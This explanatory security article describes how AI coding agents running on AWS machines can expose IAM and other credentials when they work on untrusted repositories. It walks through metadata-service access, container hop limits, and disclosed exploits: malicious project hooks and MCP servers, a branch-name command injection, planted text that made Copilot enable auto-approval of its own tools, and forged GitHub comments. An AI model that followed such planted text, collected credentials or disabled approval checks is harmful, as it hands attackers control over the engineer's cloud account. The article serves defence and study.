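# AI coding and security agents on cloud machines: how untrusted repositories expose IAM credentials, and how to limit the damage

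## What is at risk when an AI agent works on a stranger's code in the cloud?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands and acts on the results, with little or no human approval. A coding agent writes, builds, tests or repairs software. A security agent examines code for vulnerabilities or malware, or reviews proposed changes for security. Engineers often run both kinds of agent on rented cloud machines, and much of the code they work on comes from strangers, such as the maintainers of an open-source library. A repository is untrusted if an attacker may have written its contents, settings or history.

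The rented machine usually has its own identity with the cloud provider. Programs on the machine, including a stranger's, can use that identity to read stored files or call other services without a password. An attacker who gets one program to run there may obtain credentials for part of a company's cloud account. The main example below is Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose virtual machines are called EC2 instances. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure have close equivalents.

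### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The software around the model combines the engineer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, typically a shell command. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of calls.

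When the model requests a README file, the software adds the file's text to the prompt, which already contains the engineer's instructions. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one until the conversation grows too long and the software replaces it with a summary. A sentence added in the first minute can therefore still influence the model an hour later, during a different part of the job.

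Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in much the same way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. In a stranger's repository, both test runs execute the stranger's code, even if nobody has fooled the model.

These commands are ordinary programs, and the operating system normally runs each program under the user account of whatever started it, with a copy of its environment variables (named settings that often hold keys). The agent's shell inherits both from the agent, and the test runner inherits them from the shell. Anthropic describes the agent's reach in the terminal as "Any command you could run". Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*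 that a hijacked assistant runs commands with the developer's privileges. In their tests, hijacked assistants searched the disk for stored AWS credentials and for SSH keys, which allow logins to other machines.

Agents can ask for approval before they act. In Claude Code's manual mode, the engineer approves file edits and shell commands, but recent versions start interactive sessions in an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. In either mode, approval doesn't limit what a command can reach once it is running, so a test run that the engineer has approved can still access everything the account can.

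### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it into the system (direct injection) or leave it somewhere the system will later read (indirect injection). Indirect injection matters most for an agent working on a stranger's code, because any comment, file name or error message in the project could contain it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV saying to approve it for interview, and the recruiter's AI screening tool does so.

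David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, disputes the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and that operation doesn't distinguish instructions from data.

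Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put this into mathematics. A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using one lookup table for everything. The word "delete" gets the same vector whether the engineer wrote it or a stranger did. The attention layers then compute each position's new vector as a weighted sum over the positions available to it, trusted and untrusted together. Suppose a detector looks at one such vector, Z, and has to guess which side it came from. If both sides are equally likely, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is

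P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sides' distributions of Z lie. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap. From this and two further steps Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working purely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

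The raw vectors for instructions and data certainly overlap because both use the same vocabulary, but the proof only assumes that they overlap in deeper layers, where position and context have already changed the vectors. The result rules out a guarantee of zero errors, but the error rate can still be very small. It also doesn't apply to systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls go through.

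Some evidence suggests that the assumption holds in real models. The software labels each piece of text with a role, such as user or tool, and the model is trained to give some roles more weight than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models represent those roles internally and found that they represent injected text in the same region as the trusted role it imitates. The text's style affects this representation more than its label does. If a line in a tool's output reads like a user's request, the model can therefore give it a user's authority.

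Researchers are still working on how to make models distinguish instructions from data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (October 2026) trains models on explicitly structured prompts that include decoy instructions, because ordinary models have no built-in way to tell the two apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics and poses the separation of instructions from data as a research problem, "if attainable". AWS warns its customers in *Balancing speed and safety* that a model "can't reliably separate instructions from data in a single context window".

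Models sometimes ignore planted instructions, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. But an engineer can't know in advance whether an injection will succeed. David C recommends designing for the worst case, which he defines as the attacker having direct access to whatever tools the model can call. If one of those tools is a shell, the attacker in that case can do everything the account can do on that machine, which generally includes obtaining cloud credentials.

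### Roles, policies and temporary credentials

Identity and Access Management (IAM) controls who may do what in AWS. Programs sign their requests to AWS with credentials, and AWS checks the policies that apply to the identity behind the signature. A policy is a short document made up of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions such as a login with a second factor. AWS refuses anything that no policy allows, and an explicit denial overrides a permission.

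An IAM role is an identity that doesn't belong to any one person. Each role needs a trust policy, which lists who may take it on, and a permissions policy, which lists what the role can do. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a role has no password or permanent keys. Instead, a person, program or AWS service that takes on the role receives temporary credentials. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that these can last from a few minutes to several hours and work almost exactly like permanent keys until they expire. Anyone who holds them can act as the role, unless a policy adds a condition that the holder doesn't meet.

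AWS's *Use an IAM role to grant permissions to applications* uses the example of a photo application to show how a machine gets a role. An administrator creates a role called Get-pics. Its permissions policy allows read-only access to one bucket of photos (a named container in S3, AWS's file storage), and its trust policy allows EC2 instances to assume the role. A developer then launches an instance and assigns the role to it through a wrapper called an instance profile. When the application runs, it gets temporary credentials from the metadata service, a local network address that programs on the instance can query, and uses them to read the bucket. AWS supplies new credentials before the old ones expire.

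This improves on what came before because the developer never handles a key, so there is no permanent key to paste into source code or forget on a disk. The drawback, described in a note on the same page, is that an instance has a single role, and every program running on it gets all of that role's permissions. AWS can't tell from the signature whether a request made as Get-pics came from the photo application or from a script that arrived inside somebody's package.

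AWS describes a related danger with human users. In its example, Alice is allowed only to launch instances and use storage. If she can launch an instance with a stronger role, she can log in to it, collect the role's credentials and do things her own account forbids. AWS's remedy is to restrict which roles Alice can assign to an instance. A stranger's program on an agent's machine is in roughly the same position as Alice, but this restriction doesn't stop it, because the restriction is checked when the engineer assigns the role.

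The risk depends on what the role allows. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* advises least privilege, or granting only the permissions a task needs, but notes that people sometimes grant more when they first create a role. Many instances can also share one role, and a role that covers ten different jobs gives each job more permissions than it needs.

This can go wrong without an attacker. In December 2025 AWS had a brief interruption to Cost Explorer, its tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon rejected that account and blamed a misconfigured role, adding that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected". Even if Amazon is right about the cause, its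 explanation illustrates the risk that a role allows more than the people using it realise, and that an agent acting under it gets those extra permissions too.

### Whose credentials?

When people say an agent exposes "the engineer's credentials", they can mean at least three things, which are found in different places and need different fixes.

The instance's role belongs to the machine. Its credentials are available whether or not the engineer has ever logged in, and they renew themselves.

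An engineer who signs in to AWS from the instance to fix a problem may also leave their own credentials in the home directory. These carry the engineer's permissions, which are often far wider than the machine's. A login through IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, leaves temporary credentials, but AWS classes an IAM user's access keys as long-term credentials that do not expire. AWS tells customers not to store such keys on its machines and to assign a role instead.

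Coding agents have given developers a new reason to keep AWS keys in a file. Imperva's *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?* describes developers who run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for calling hosted models. The setup can involve putting AWS keys in the agent's settings file, and the easiest keys to use are the developer's everyday ones. The agent loads them as environment variables, so every shell command and MCP server it starts inherits them. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, and they often run on the same machine. A developer who only wanted to enable model calls has in effect also given these processes access to production databases. Imperva sells security products, but this inheritance is standard Unix behaviour that anyone can check.

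Secrets unrelated to IAM, such as tokens for code repositories, signing keys and API keys for a model provider, are also at risk. On Linux, Claude Code stores its keys in a file that only the owning account can read. This keeps out other users but not the agent's own commands, which ordinarily run as that account. Anthropic protects repository credentials more strongly in the version of Claude Code that it hosts. According to its *Beyond permission prompts*, those credentials stay outside the agent's environment, and a separate service attaches them to approved requests.

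Narrowing the instance's role does nothing about an access key in the home directory, and deleting that key does nothing about a repository token.

### Two hundred packages

In our hypothetical running example, an engineer wants to know whether any of the 200 third-party packages her company depends on contains malware. She starts one EC2 instance, attaches an IAM role to it, and sets an agent to check the packages. For each package, the agent fetches an archive from an S3 bucket, unpacks it, reads the code, perhaps builds it and runs its tests, sends what it has read to a hosted model, and writes a report to storage.

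The agent therefore needs AWS permissions to read one set of files, write another, and call a model if the model runs on Bedrock. It doesn't need to start machines, query databases or change anyone's permissions. But it may have access to much more: the role and whatever its policy allows, the engineer's own credentials if she signed in during setup, a repository token if she used one to collect some of the packages, and an API key if the model comes from another provider.

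All 200 packages pass through the same machine, so an attacker needs only one of them to take control of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each package independently had a 1% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 0.1% per package, it would still be about 18%. Starting a fresh conversation for each package would remove the previous package's text from the prompt, but it wouldn't undo any changes that package had made to the machine.

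An attacker can harm the engineer's company through those credentials only if four things happen in order. First, hostile content reaches the machine. Second, it gains control of a program there, either by steering the agent's commands through prompt injection or because the agent runs the package's code while building or testing it. Third, that program gets access to credentials. Fourth, the attacker uses them, either by copying them elsewhere or by having the hijacked agent make AWS requests from the instance, in which case the attacker never needs to see a key. The engineer can do little about the first step, since she gave the agent the job of reading strangers' packages. Her choices about the machine and its IAM role mostly affect the other three.

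## How do the machine's credentials reach the programs an agent runs?

Suppose one of the 200 packages contains a hostile test script, and the agent runs it. The script can get the credentials for the instance's role from the metadata service, which provides them to any program on the machine that requests them. It can then act under that role without needing a password or exploiting a software flaw.

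### From the role to a request

Once the engineer launches an instance with a role's instance profile, the metadata service provides temporary credentials for that role: an access key ID, a secret key and a session token. A program needs all three to sign its requests to AWS.

The service answers at the same address on every instance, 169.254.169.254. Only software on the instance can reach it, according to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. *ECS on EC2* (2025), by the security consultancy Latacora, notes that the cloud firewalls customers set up around their instances (security groups and network access control lists) can't block this traffic.

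Most programs use one of AWS's software libraries (SDKs) or its command-line tool to get credentials and sign requests. When the agent runs a command to fetch a package archive from S3, the tool gets the role's credentials from the metadata service, signs the request and sends it. S3 checks the signature and the role's policy, then returns the archive. A hostile test script can use the same library or contact the metadata service directly, and it receives the same credentials.

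An instance launched without an IAM role still has some credentials. AWS gives every instance an "instance identity role", whose credentials are always in the metadata. AWS lists only a handful of services that accept them, mostly to confirm which machine is calling, so an attacker can do little with them. But one of those services, Systems Manager, can use that identity to register the machine and then pass it a management role if the account has that option turned on. A machine may therefore have a role even if the engineer who launched it left the role field blank.

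### Expiry and renewal

A program that takes on a role directly gets credentials for one hour by default. It can request anything from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum session length, which an administrator can set between 1 and 12 hours. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* says this maximum doesn't apply to the credentials EC2 delivers to an instance, so lowering the maximum won't shorten how long those credentials last. AWS says only that they are valid "for a limited period of time". The security company Uptycs puts their lifetime at six hours.

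New credentials appear at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, and the libraries pick them up automatically. Stolen credentials copied to another computer therefore soon stop working, but a program that stays on the instance can keep collecting new ones. If the engineer needs a week to get through her packages, a process left behind by the third one can do this for the rest of the week.

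### Where a library looks for credentials

The metadata service is only one of several sources. A library checks them in a fixed order and stops at the first valid credentials, a procedure that AWS calls the credential provider chain. In AWS's older Java library the order is:

1. environment variables that contain access keys
2. settings of the Java program itself
3. a web identity token, which the library exchanges for a role's credentials
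4. the shared credentials file in the user's home directory
5. the container service, if an environment variable points to it
6. the metadata service

The order differs slightly in other languages. AWS's PHP library also checks environment variables, then web identity, then files, while its Rust library goes straight from environment variables to the shared files. The metadata service generally comes late, and a client that already has valid credentials never contacts it, as AWS's *IMDS credential provider* explains.

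If an engineer puts her own keys in environment variables to fix a problem and then starts the agent from the same shell, the agent's ordinary AWS commands run under her identity. They can do everything she can, even if she narrows the instance's role.

A hostile program can also ignore this order, check every source and keep any credentials it finds. AWS offers an environment variable that makes its libraries skip the metadata service, but the service still responds to programs that contact it directly.

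### Environment variables, files and logins

Programs inherit environment variables from the program that launches them, and coding agents use this. In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) notes that Claude Code passes its session ID to the tools it launches in an environment variable, and Codex does the same with its thread ID. Steele wants to use these IDs to tell an agent's AWS activity from an engineer's. A test script from an untrusted repository inherits an access key in the agent's environment the same way, so it can read the key without opening a file.

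Each program gets its own copy of the environment, so deleting the key from the engineer's shell doesn't remove it from an agent that is already running. Starting the tests with a clean environment gives only limited protection, because on Linux a process can generally read the environment of other processes under the same user account, including the agent that launched the tests.

AWS's tools also share two files in the home directory, one for settings and one for credentials. The credentials file may contain an IAM user's permanent keys. Even if the settings file contains no secrets, a program can read it to find another role to try. AWS's *Assume role credential provider* describes a setting that uses the instance's role to obtain credentials for a second role, which may have wider permissions.

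When an engineer signs in through IAM Identity Center, the command-line tool also stores a token in her home directory so that she doesn't have to sign in again for every command. That token works for every account and role the company has assigned to her, so it can give more access than the credentials she is using. Newer libraries can also use an existing login to the AWS web console.

### The two versions of the metadata service

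Version 1 of the metadata service answers a single plain web request, so an outsider can exploit it by getting a program on the instance to send that request. Many web applications fetch an address that a user supplies, for example to preview a linked page. If the application doesn't check the address, an outsider can enter the metadata service's address and read the role's credentials in the reply. This attack, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), doesn't require the outsider to run any code on the machine.

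The best-known case is the 2019 breach of the US bank Capital One. The intruder relayed requests to the metadata service through a misconfigured web application firewall and obtained the credentials of the firewall's role. That role could read S3 buckets, which let the intruder copy data on about 106 million people.

AWS launched version 2 in November of that year. A program must now open a session with a PUT request, a type of web request normally used for uploading data. The service replies with a secret session token, and the program has to include the token in a header of every later request. The token lasts up to six hours and works only on the instance where the session began. (It isn't the session token that forms part of the AWS credentials, and its expiry has no effect on credentials a program has already collected.)

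An outsider who can only choose the address a request goes to can't do any of this. AWS found that the vast majority of third-party web application firewalls block PUT requests. The service also refuses to issue a token if the request carries the header that proxies normally add to forwarded requests.

But version 2 doesn't check which program sends the request. AWS writes that the software "gets [the token] for itself with the PUT request", and a stranger's test script or a shell command that a hijacked agent runs can send that request as easily as the photo application can. Version 2 protects against outsiders who need something on the machine to forward their request, but the code in the engineer's 200 packages is already on the machine.

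Version 2 does help with one kind of agent, which has no shell and whose only tool runs on the instance and fetches web pages with plain requests. A prompt injection can make such an agent request the credentials, much as an attacker could with the link-preview application. Version 2 would reject that request, whereas version 1 would return the credentials.

### The hop limit

Version 2 also has a protection that affects containers, where engineers often run an agent's tests. A container gives a program its own view of the disk and usually of the network, but the program still runs on the host machine's kernel. A number called the hop limit partly determines whether the program can reach the metadata service.

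Every internet packet carries a counter. Each device that forwards the packet subtracts 1 and discards the packet when the counter reaches 0. The hop limit is the counter's starting value, from 1 to 64, on the reply that carries version 2's session token. AWS introduced it to stop tokens from reaching outsiders through instances misconfigured as routers.

With a hop limit of 1, the reply takes these paths:

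- **To a process on the host:** The reply reaches the instance with its counter at 1. Nothing has to pass it on, so the process gets the token.
- **To a container on a bridged network:** This is Docker's default. The container sits on a virtual network inside the host, and the host has to route the reply to it. The host subtracts 1, the counter reaches 0 and the host discards the packet. With a hop limit of 2 the packet would arrive.
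- **To a container that shares the host's network:** There is no virtual network to cross, so the token arrives just as it does for a process on the host.

Latacora tested this on ECS, one of AWS's container services, with version 2 of the metadata service required and the hop limit set to 1. The bridged container couldn't reach the metadata service, but the one on the host's network could. A container with its own network interface, the mode AWS recommends, could also reach it because the host doesn't have to route its traffic. ECS has a separate option to block access in that mode.

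The hop limit also doesn't block version 1 requests, which use no token. Convox, which sells a hosting platform on AWS, warns in *imds_http_hop_limit* that version 1 requests from containers succeed whatever the limit is. To keep a bridged container from reaching the role with these settings, an operator therefore has to both set the limit to 1 and disable version 1.

### What AWS sets by default

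Few instances launch with that combination. AWS chooses each setting separately, using the value given at launch if there is one, otherwise the account's default for that region, and otherwise the value from the machine image (the disk template from which the instance starts).

An instance started from an image labelled as supporting version 2 accepts only version 2 and has a hop limit of 2. AWS's *IMDSv2* says this is the default for Amazon Linux 2023, "to allow for containerized workload support". Without the label, the hop limit is 1, but AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* shows that the instance accepts both versions. A bridged container can get the role's credentials in both cases, because a hop limit of 2 lets the token through and version 1 doesn't need one. However, an unlabelled image should keep bridged containers out on instance types released since mid-2024,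 because AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) announced that these types would accept only version 2 unless the customer chose otherwise.

Docker's default network no longer reliably blocks access to the instance metadata service. The security researcher Frichette and AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* both give version 2's default hop limit as 1, which a bridged container can't get past. That was the original design, but a labelled image or an account default can now raise the limit to 2. Changes to account defaults only apply to new launches, so a company has to configure its older machines separately.

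AWS's documentation gives conflicting advice on the hop limit for containers. *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* recommends a limit of 2. *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* explains that with a limit of 1, a program in a container may wait for a reply that never comes. The guide for EKS, AWS's Kubernetes service, suggests a limit of 1 as one way to keep containers from using the host's permissions. The EC2 advice is meant to keep a customer's own software working, so it is less useful to someone who runs untrusted code.

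### Containers with their own roles

AWS's container services can give a container its own role. On ECS, this is called the task role, because ECS calls a running group of containers a task. It is separate from the role that the underlying instance needs to join the cluster. The library finds the task role's credentials before it tries the metadata service, so an ordinary program in the task uses the task's permissions.

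Giving each ECS task its own role doesn't remove the instance's role. AWS warns that even then, containers "are not a security boundary". Tasks on the same EC2 instance may be able to obtain each other's credentials and the instance's. In 2025, Sweet Security researchers used a container with a weak role to obtain the credentials of more privileged tasks on the same machine. According to Latacora, the attack started by fetching the instance's own credentials from the metadata service. Fargate, the version of ECS in which AWS runs the machines, gives each task its own kernel and network interface.

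Tasks that share the host's network are the hardest to block from instance metadata. AWS's *How can I prevent containers from accessing Amazon EC2 instance metadata* says access can't be prevented for these tasks. Latacora found an ECS setting that does prevent it, but the setting also stops the task from using its own role.

Kubernetes has the same problem. It runs containers in groups called pods, on machines called nodes. EKS can give a pod its own role through either IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA) or the newer EKS Pod Identity. But every node also has a role, which lets it do things like attach network interfaces and look up information about the cluster. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* says that pods usually shouldn't inherit these privileges. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials*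 stresses that requiring version 2 of the metadata service isn't enough to keep pods from getting the node's credentials, and that the hop limit has to be 1. Some companies can't make that change right away because their software depends on the node's role, often without anyone having decided that it should. Convox sets the limit to 3 by default to keep such software running.

KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported that in December 2026 AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents. According to 林's *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (2026), AWS compares a program's runtime environment with a template before issuing a credential. The credential is either a signed token that lasts up to an hour or a certificate that lasts 1 to 12 hours. The article lists support for EKS and two parts of Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents,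 but not for plain EC2 instances like the engineer's.

The table shows what each kind of program can normally obtain on AWS, assuming it hasn't broken out of its container or gained administrator rights.

| Program | The instance's role | The engineer's keys and logins | A container's own role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command the agent runs on the host | Yes | Yes, if they are in its environment or home directory | Not unless the agent's account controls the containers |
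| Program under another user account on the host | Yes | Not if file permissions keep it out | Not normally |
| Bridged container, version 2 required, hop limit 1 | No | Only if someone passes them in | Yes, its own |
| Bridged container, hop limit 2 or version 1 allowed | Yes | Only if someone passes them in | Yes, its own |
| ECS task with its own network interface | Yes, unless ECS's blocking option is on | Only if someone passes them in | Yes, its own |
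| Container on the host's network | Yes, with few exceptions | Only if someone passes them in | Yes, if the settings allow it |
| Outsider using a web application that forwards plain requests | Only through version 1 | Not through the metadata service | Not normally |

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Azure work in much the same way. A Google Cloud machine has a service account, and an Azure machine can have several managed identities. Programs query a metadata service at the same address as on AWS and receive an access token. Anyone who holds the token can use it until it expires. Google's tokens last about an hour by default, and Azure's can last up to a day.

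Neither service uses a session like version 2's. Each instead requires a fixed header, which stops an outsider who controls only the address that an application fetches. AWS argues that its design is always stricter, because many real SSRF flaws also let the attacker set headers. AWS has an interest in that comparison, but its reasoning is sound, since anyone who can send a PUT request, read the reply and put the token in a header could also send a fixed header. The difference between the designs doesn't matter for code already on the machine, and by default neither cloud checks which program is making the request. Azure's optional Metadata Security Protocol can restrict access to chosen programs and users.

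The cloud libraries search for credentials in different orders. Google's checks an environment variable that points to a credentials file, then the file saved when a developer logs in, and then the machine's service account. Azure's tries the managed identity before a developer's command-line login by default. If an engineer signs in on an Azure machine, the agent's ordinary commands are therefore less likely to run under her name, though a hostile program can still look for her login.

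In Kubernetes, Google's Workload Identity Federation for GKE puts a substitute metadata server between the pod and the real one, so a pod that requests credentials gets its own rather than the node's. Azure's equivalent, Microsoft Entra Workload ID, gives the pod an identity but doesn't by itself stop it from using the node's, so Azure customers, like AWS customers, have to block that access themselves.

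## How can a repository take control of an agent?

An attacker's program can obtain the role's credentials as soon as it runs on the machine, and a repository can start one in three ways. The agent's software may act on settings stored in the project before the model has read any of it. The model may read planted text and run the command it suggests. Or the agent may, at the engineer's request, run the project's build, tests or installation scripts, which the attacker controls. Only the planted text requires the attacker to deceive the model.

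### Project settings that start programs

Coding tools let a team keep settings in the repository so that everyone who copies the project gets the same setup. Some of these settings name programs for the tool to start, such as MCP servers or hooks (commands that run at fixed points, such as the start of a session). The tool starts them without any input from the model, and anyone who can write to the repository can choose which programs these are.

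Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, had a flaw of this kind. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, its extension for code editors such as VS Code started the MCP servers listed in a file in the project. Each entry in that file is a command with its arguments, so a "server" could be any program. Each server also received a copy of all the user's environment variables. For a developer working with AWS, these typically include AWS credentials.

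Wiz, a cloud security company, tested this with a tiny repository. The repository's fake server queried AWS for the identity it was running under, and the response identified the developer's active session. The server didn't have to open a credentials file or contact the metadata service. On an EC2 instance, it could have used the metadata service to collect the machine's role credentials along with the developer's keys.

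Wiz reported the flaw on April 20, 2026, and AWS deployed a fix on May 12. The details came out in late June as CVE-2026-12957, the flaw's public identifier. Amazon Q now asks the user before starting a server defined in a project file. The fix installs automatically unless the customer's network settings block it, so cloud machines with tightly restricted internet access are among the most likely to miss it.

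The two companies disagree about how exposed users were. Wiz writes that there was "no workspace trust check", while AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the flaw "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". Both could be right if VS Code showed its own trust prompt first and the extension added no check of its own, but neither company says this. Wiz also writes in one passage that the servers start as soon as the folder opens, and in another that they start only when the user activates Amazon Q. These differences matter for developers who declined to trust the folder, but those who accepted were at risk on either account, because the old version had no separate prompt about the servers.

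The AWS bulletin covers a second flaw, in which a link inside the project could point to a file outside the trusted folder. AWS fixed this flaw in version 1.69.0 of the underlying software, so version 1.65.0, which Wiz lists as fixed, still has it.

Claude Code has had several flaws of the same family. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three that they found at the security company Check Point, all of which used settings stored in the project:

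- **Hooks:** The researchers added a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code's trust dialog said it might execute files "with your permission", which suggested that another question would follow. They accepted, and the calculator opened at once. Anthropic strengthened the warning in August 2025.
- **MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536):** The new dialog warned about MCP servers, but a project's settings could approve that project's own servers in advance. The calculator now opened on top of the dialog, before anyone had answered it. Since September 2025, servers have had to wait for the user's approval.
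- **API keys (CVE-2026-21852):** A project setting could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust dialog, and each contained the user's full Anthropic API key. An attacker could therefore collect the key without running any program on the machine. In December 2025 Anthropic made Claude Code hold all requests until the user has trusted the folder.

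An Anthropic key can expose more than one person's work, although it gives no access to AWS. In their own test workspace, Donenfeld and Vanunu used a key to copy an uploaded file that the service blocked them from downloading directly. They concluded that someone who stole a key could read every file a team had stored in such a workspace.

Hostile text can also be in the name of a branch (a line of development in the repository) rather than in a file. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex runs each task in a container, which copies the repository using a short-lived GitHub token. Researchers at BeyondTrust, an identity security company, found that Codex inserted the branch name into a shell command during setup. A shell treats certain characters as part of the command, so an attacker could put their own command in the branch name. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token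 theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes how the researchers used this to extract the token. An attacker who could create a branch could affect several people working on the same repository, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*.

BeyondTrust disclosed the flaw in late December 2025, and OpenAI fixed it with stricter input checks and better escaping, which makes the shell read special characters as plain text. OpenAI also reduced the token's permissions and lifetime. Like SQL injection but unlike prompt injection, this kind of flaw has a known fix.

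Vendors have fixed all these flaws, but they have mostly done so one setting at a time. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes two other paths that worked in August, after the user had trusted the project but before they had typed anything. Codex had by then added a separate review for hooks. It recorded a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user approved it. Project MCP servers got no such review and started immediately. (The fingerprint also doesn't cover a script that the hook runs, so an attacker could change the script and leave the approved definition alone.)

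Datadog used a Claude Code project setting to change where the machine looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git, the standard tool for managing code history, while it starts up, so it ran a program called "git" from inside the repository instead. Datadog argues that blocking a list of known dangerous settings will never be enough, because any program can give its own meaning to an environment variable. Datadog sells a product for monitoring coding agents, but its argument follows from how environment variables work.

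### Text that the model follows

Attackers can plant text in many places. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists rules files, code comments, documentation, package descriptions, and a project's issues (bug reports and discussions) and pull requests (proposed changes). The descriptions that MCP servers supply for their tools can also contain planted text.

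Rules files, which tell an agent how to work on a particular project, are a special case because the agent's software loads them as standing instructions. So even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could follow a stranger's rules file.

Planted text can also make an agent turn off a safeguard first. In CVE-2025-53773, which affected GitHub Copilot, an attacker placed text in an issue or code comment that a developer asked Copilot to analyse. The text presented a change to the editor's settings as part of the fix. Copilot had permission to edit the settings file, and the change turned on automatic approval for its tools, so later commands ran without the developer's approval. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval personally.

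The text doesn't need to look like an attack. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built a demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI. A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly copied project running, and the following happens:

1. Claude Code reads the setup notes, which look ordinary, and installs the packages they list.
2. It tries to use the program. The program stops with an error message, which explains that it needs initialising first and gives the command.
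3. Claude Code runs that command, which starts a setup script from the repository.
4. The script looks up a record in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Such records can hold free text, and the attacker controls this one.
5. The script runs the text as a command. This gives the attacker a live command line on the machine, under the developer's account.

The developer's terminal shows only two lines about preparing the environment. Meanwhile, the attacker can read any keys in the environment variables, including AWS keys. Because the final command is stored in DNS, the attacker can also replace it at any time without changing the repository, so a package that was harmless when tested may be harmful the next day.

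Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contains no malicious code. The final command is not in the repository, but the setup script runs whatever text the lookup returns, and a careful reviewer would question that line. Still, it is hard to say what a prompt injection filter should have caught. The error message was accurate, since the program did need initialising, and running a documented setup command is normal for an agent with this task. Hall and Engelbrecht describe one successful chain and don't report how often it works.

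### Forged data

An engineer might try to protect herself by telling the agent whom to trust, for example by asking it to fix an error using a GitHub issue, but only if the fix comes from a project maintainer. This seems sensible because GitHub supplies each comment's author and role, and a stranger controls only the body of their own comment.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeated this precaution in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The attack used a comment whose body imitated the format in which the agent's tool returns comments. The tool correctly handled it as one comment from a stranger, but the model interpreted it as two, the second apparently from a maintainer who recommended a command. The agent ran the command while still trying to do what the user had asked.

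Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary prompt injection in two formulas, slightly simplified here. I stands for the instructions, T for trusted data such as author names, U for untrusted data such as comment text, and A for the attacker's addition to U. The sign ≈ means the model responds in almost the same way to both inputs.

Injected instructions: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

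Injected data: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

In both cases the attacker can write only to U. The model treats injected instructions as part of what the user wants, and injected data as facts from a reliable source. A defence that protects I from injected instructions does not protect T from injected data.

The standard defense against forged structure in ordinary software is to escape the punctuation that separates fields, so that a parser can't mistake the attacker's text for a new field. But language models interpret punctuation approximately, so the forgery often worked even when the punctuation was escaped or plainly wrong. Stripping all such characters from untrusted text made the attack succeed much less often, but it also damaged legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths.

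In simulated office tasks with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, attacks using forged data succeeded in 49.1% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for injected instructions. An input filter caught about a third of the injected instructions but none of the 108 forgeries. One system stopped all the forgeries by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting its use, but it completed 36.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the unprotected agent. Newer models may be better at telling real fields from forged ones, but these results show that resistance to injected instructions doesn't automatically extend to forged data.

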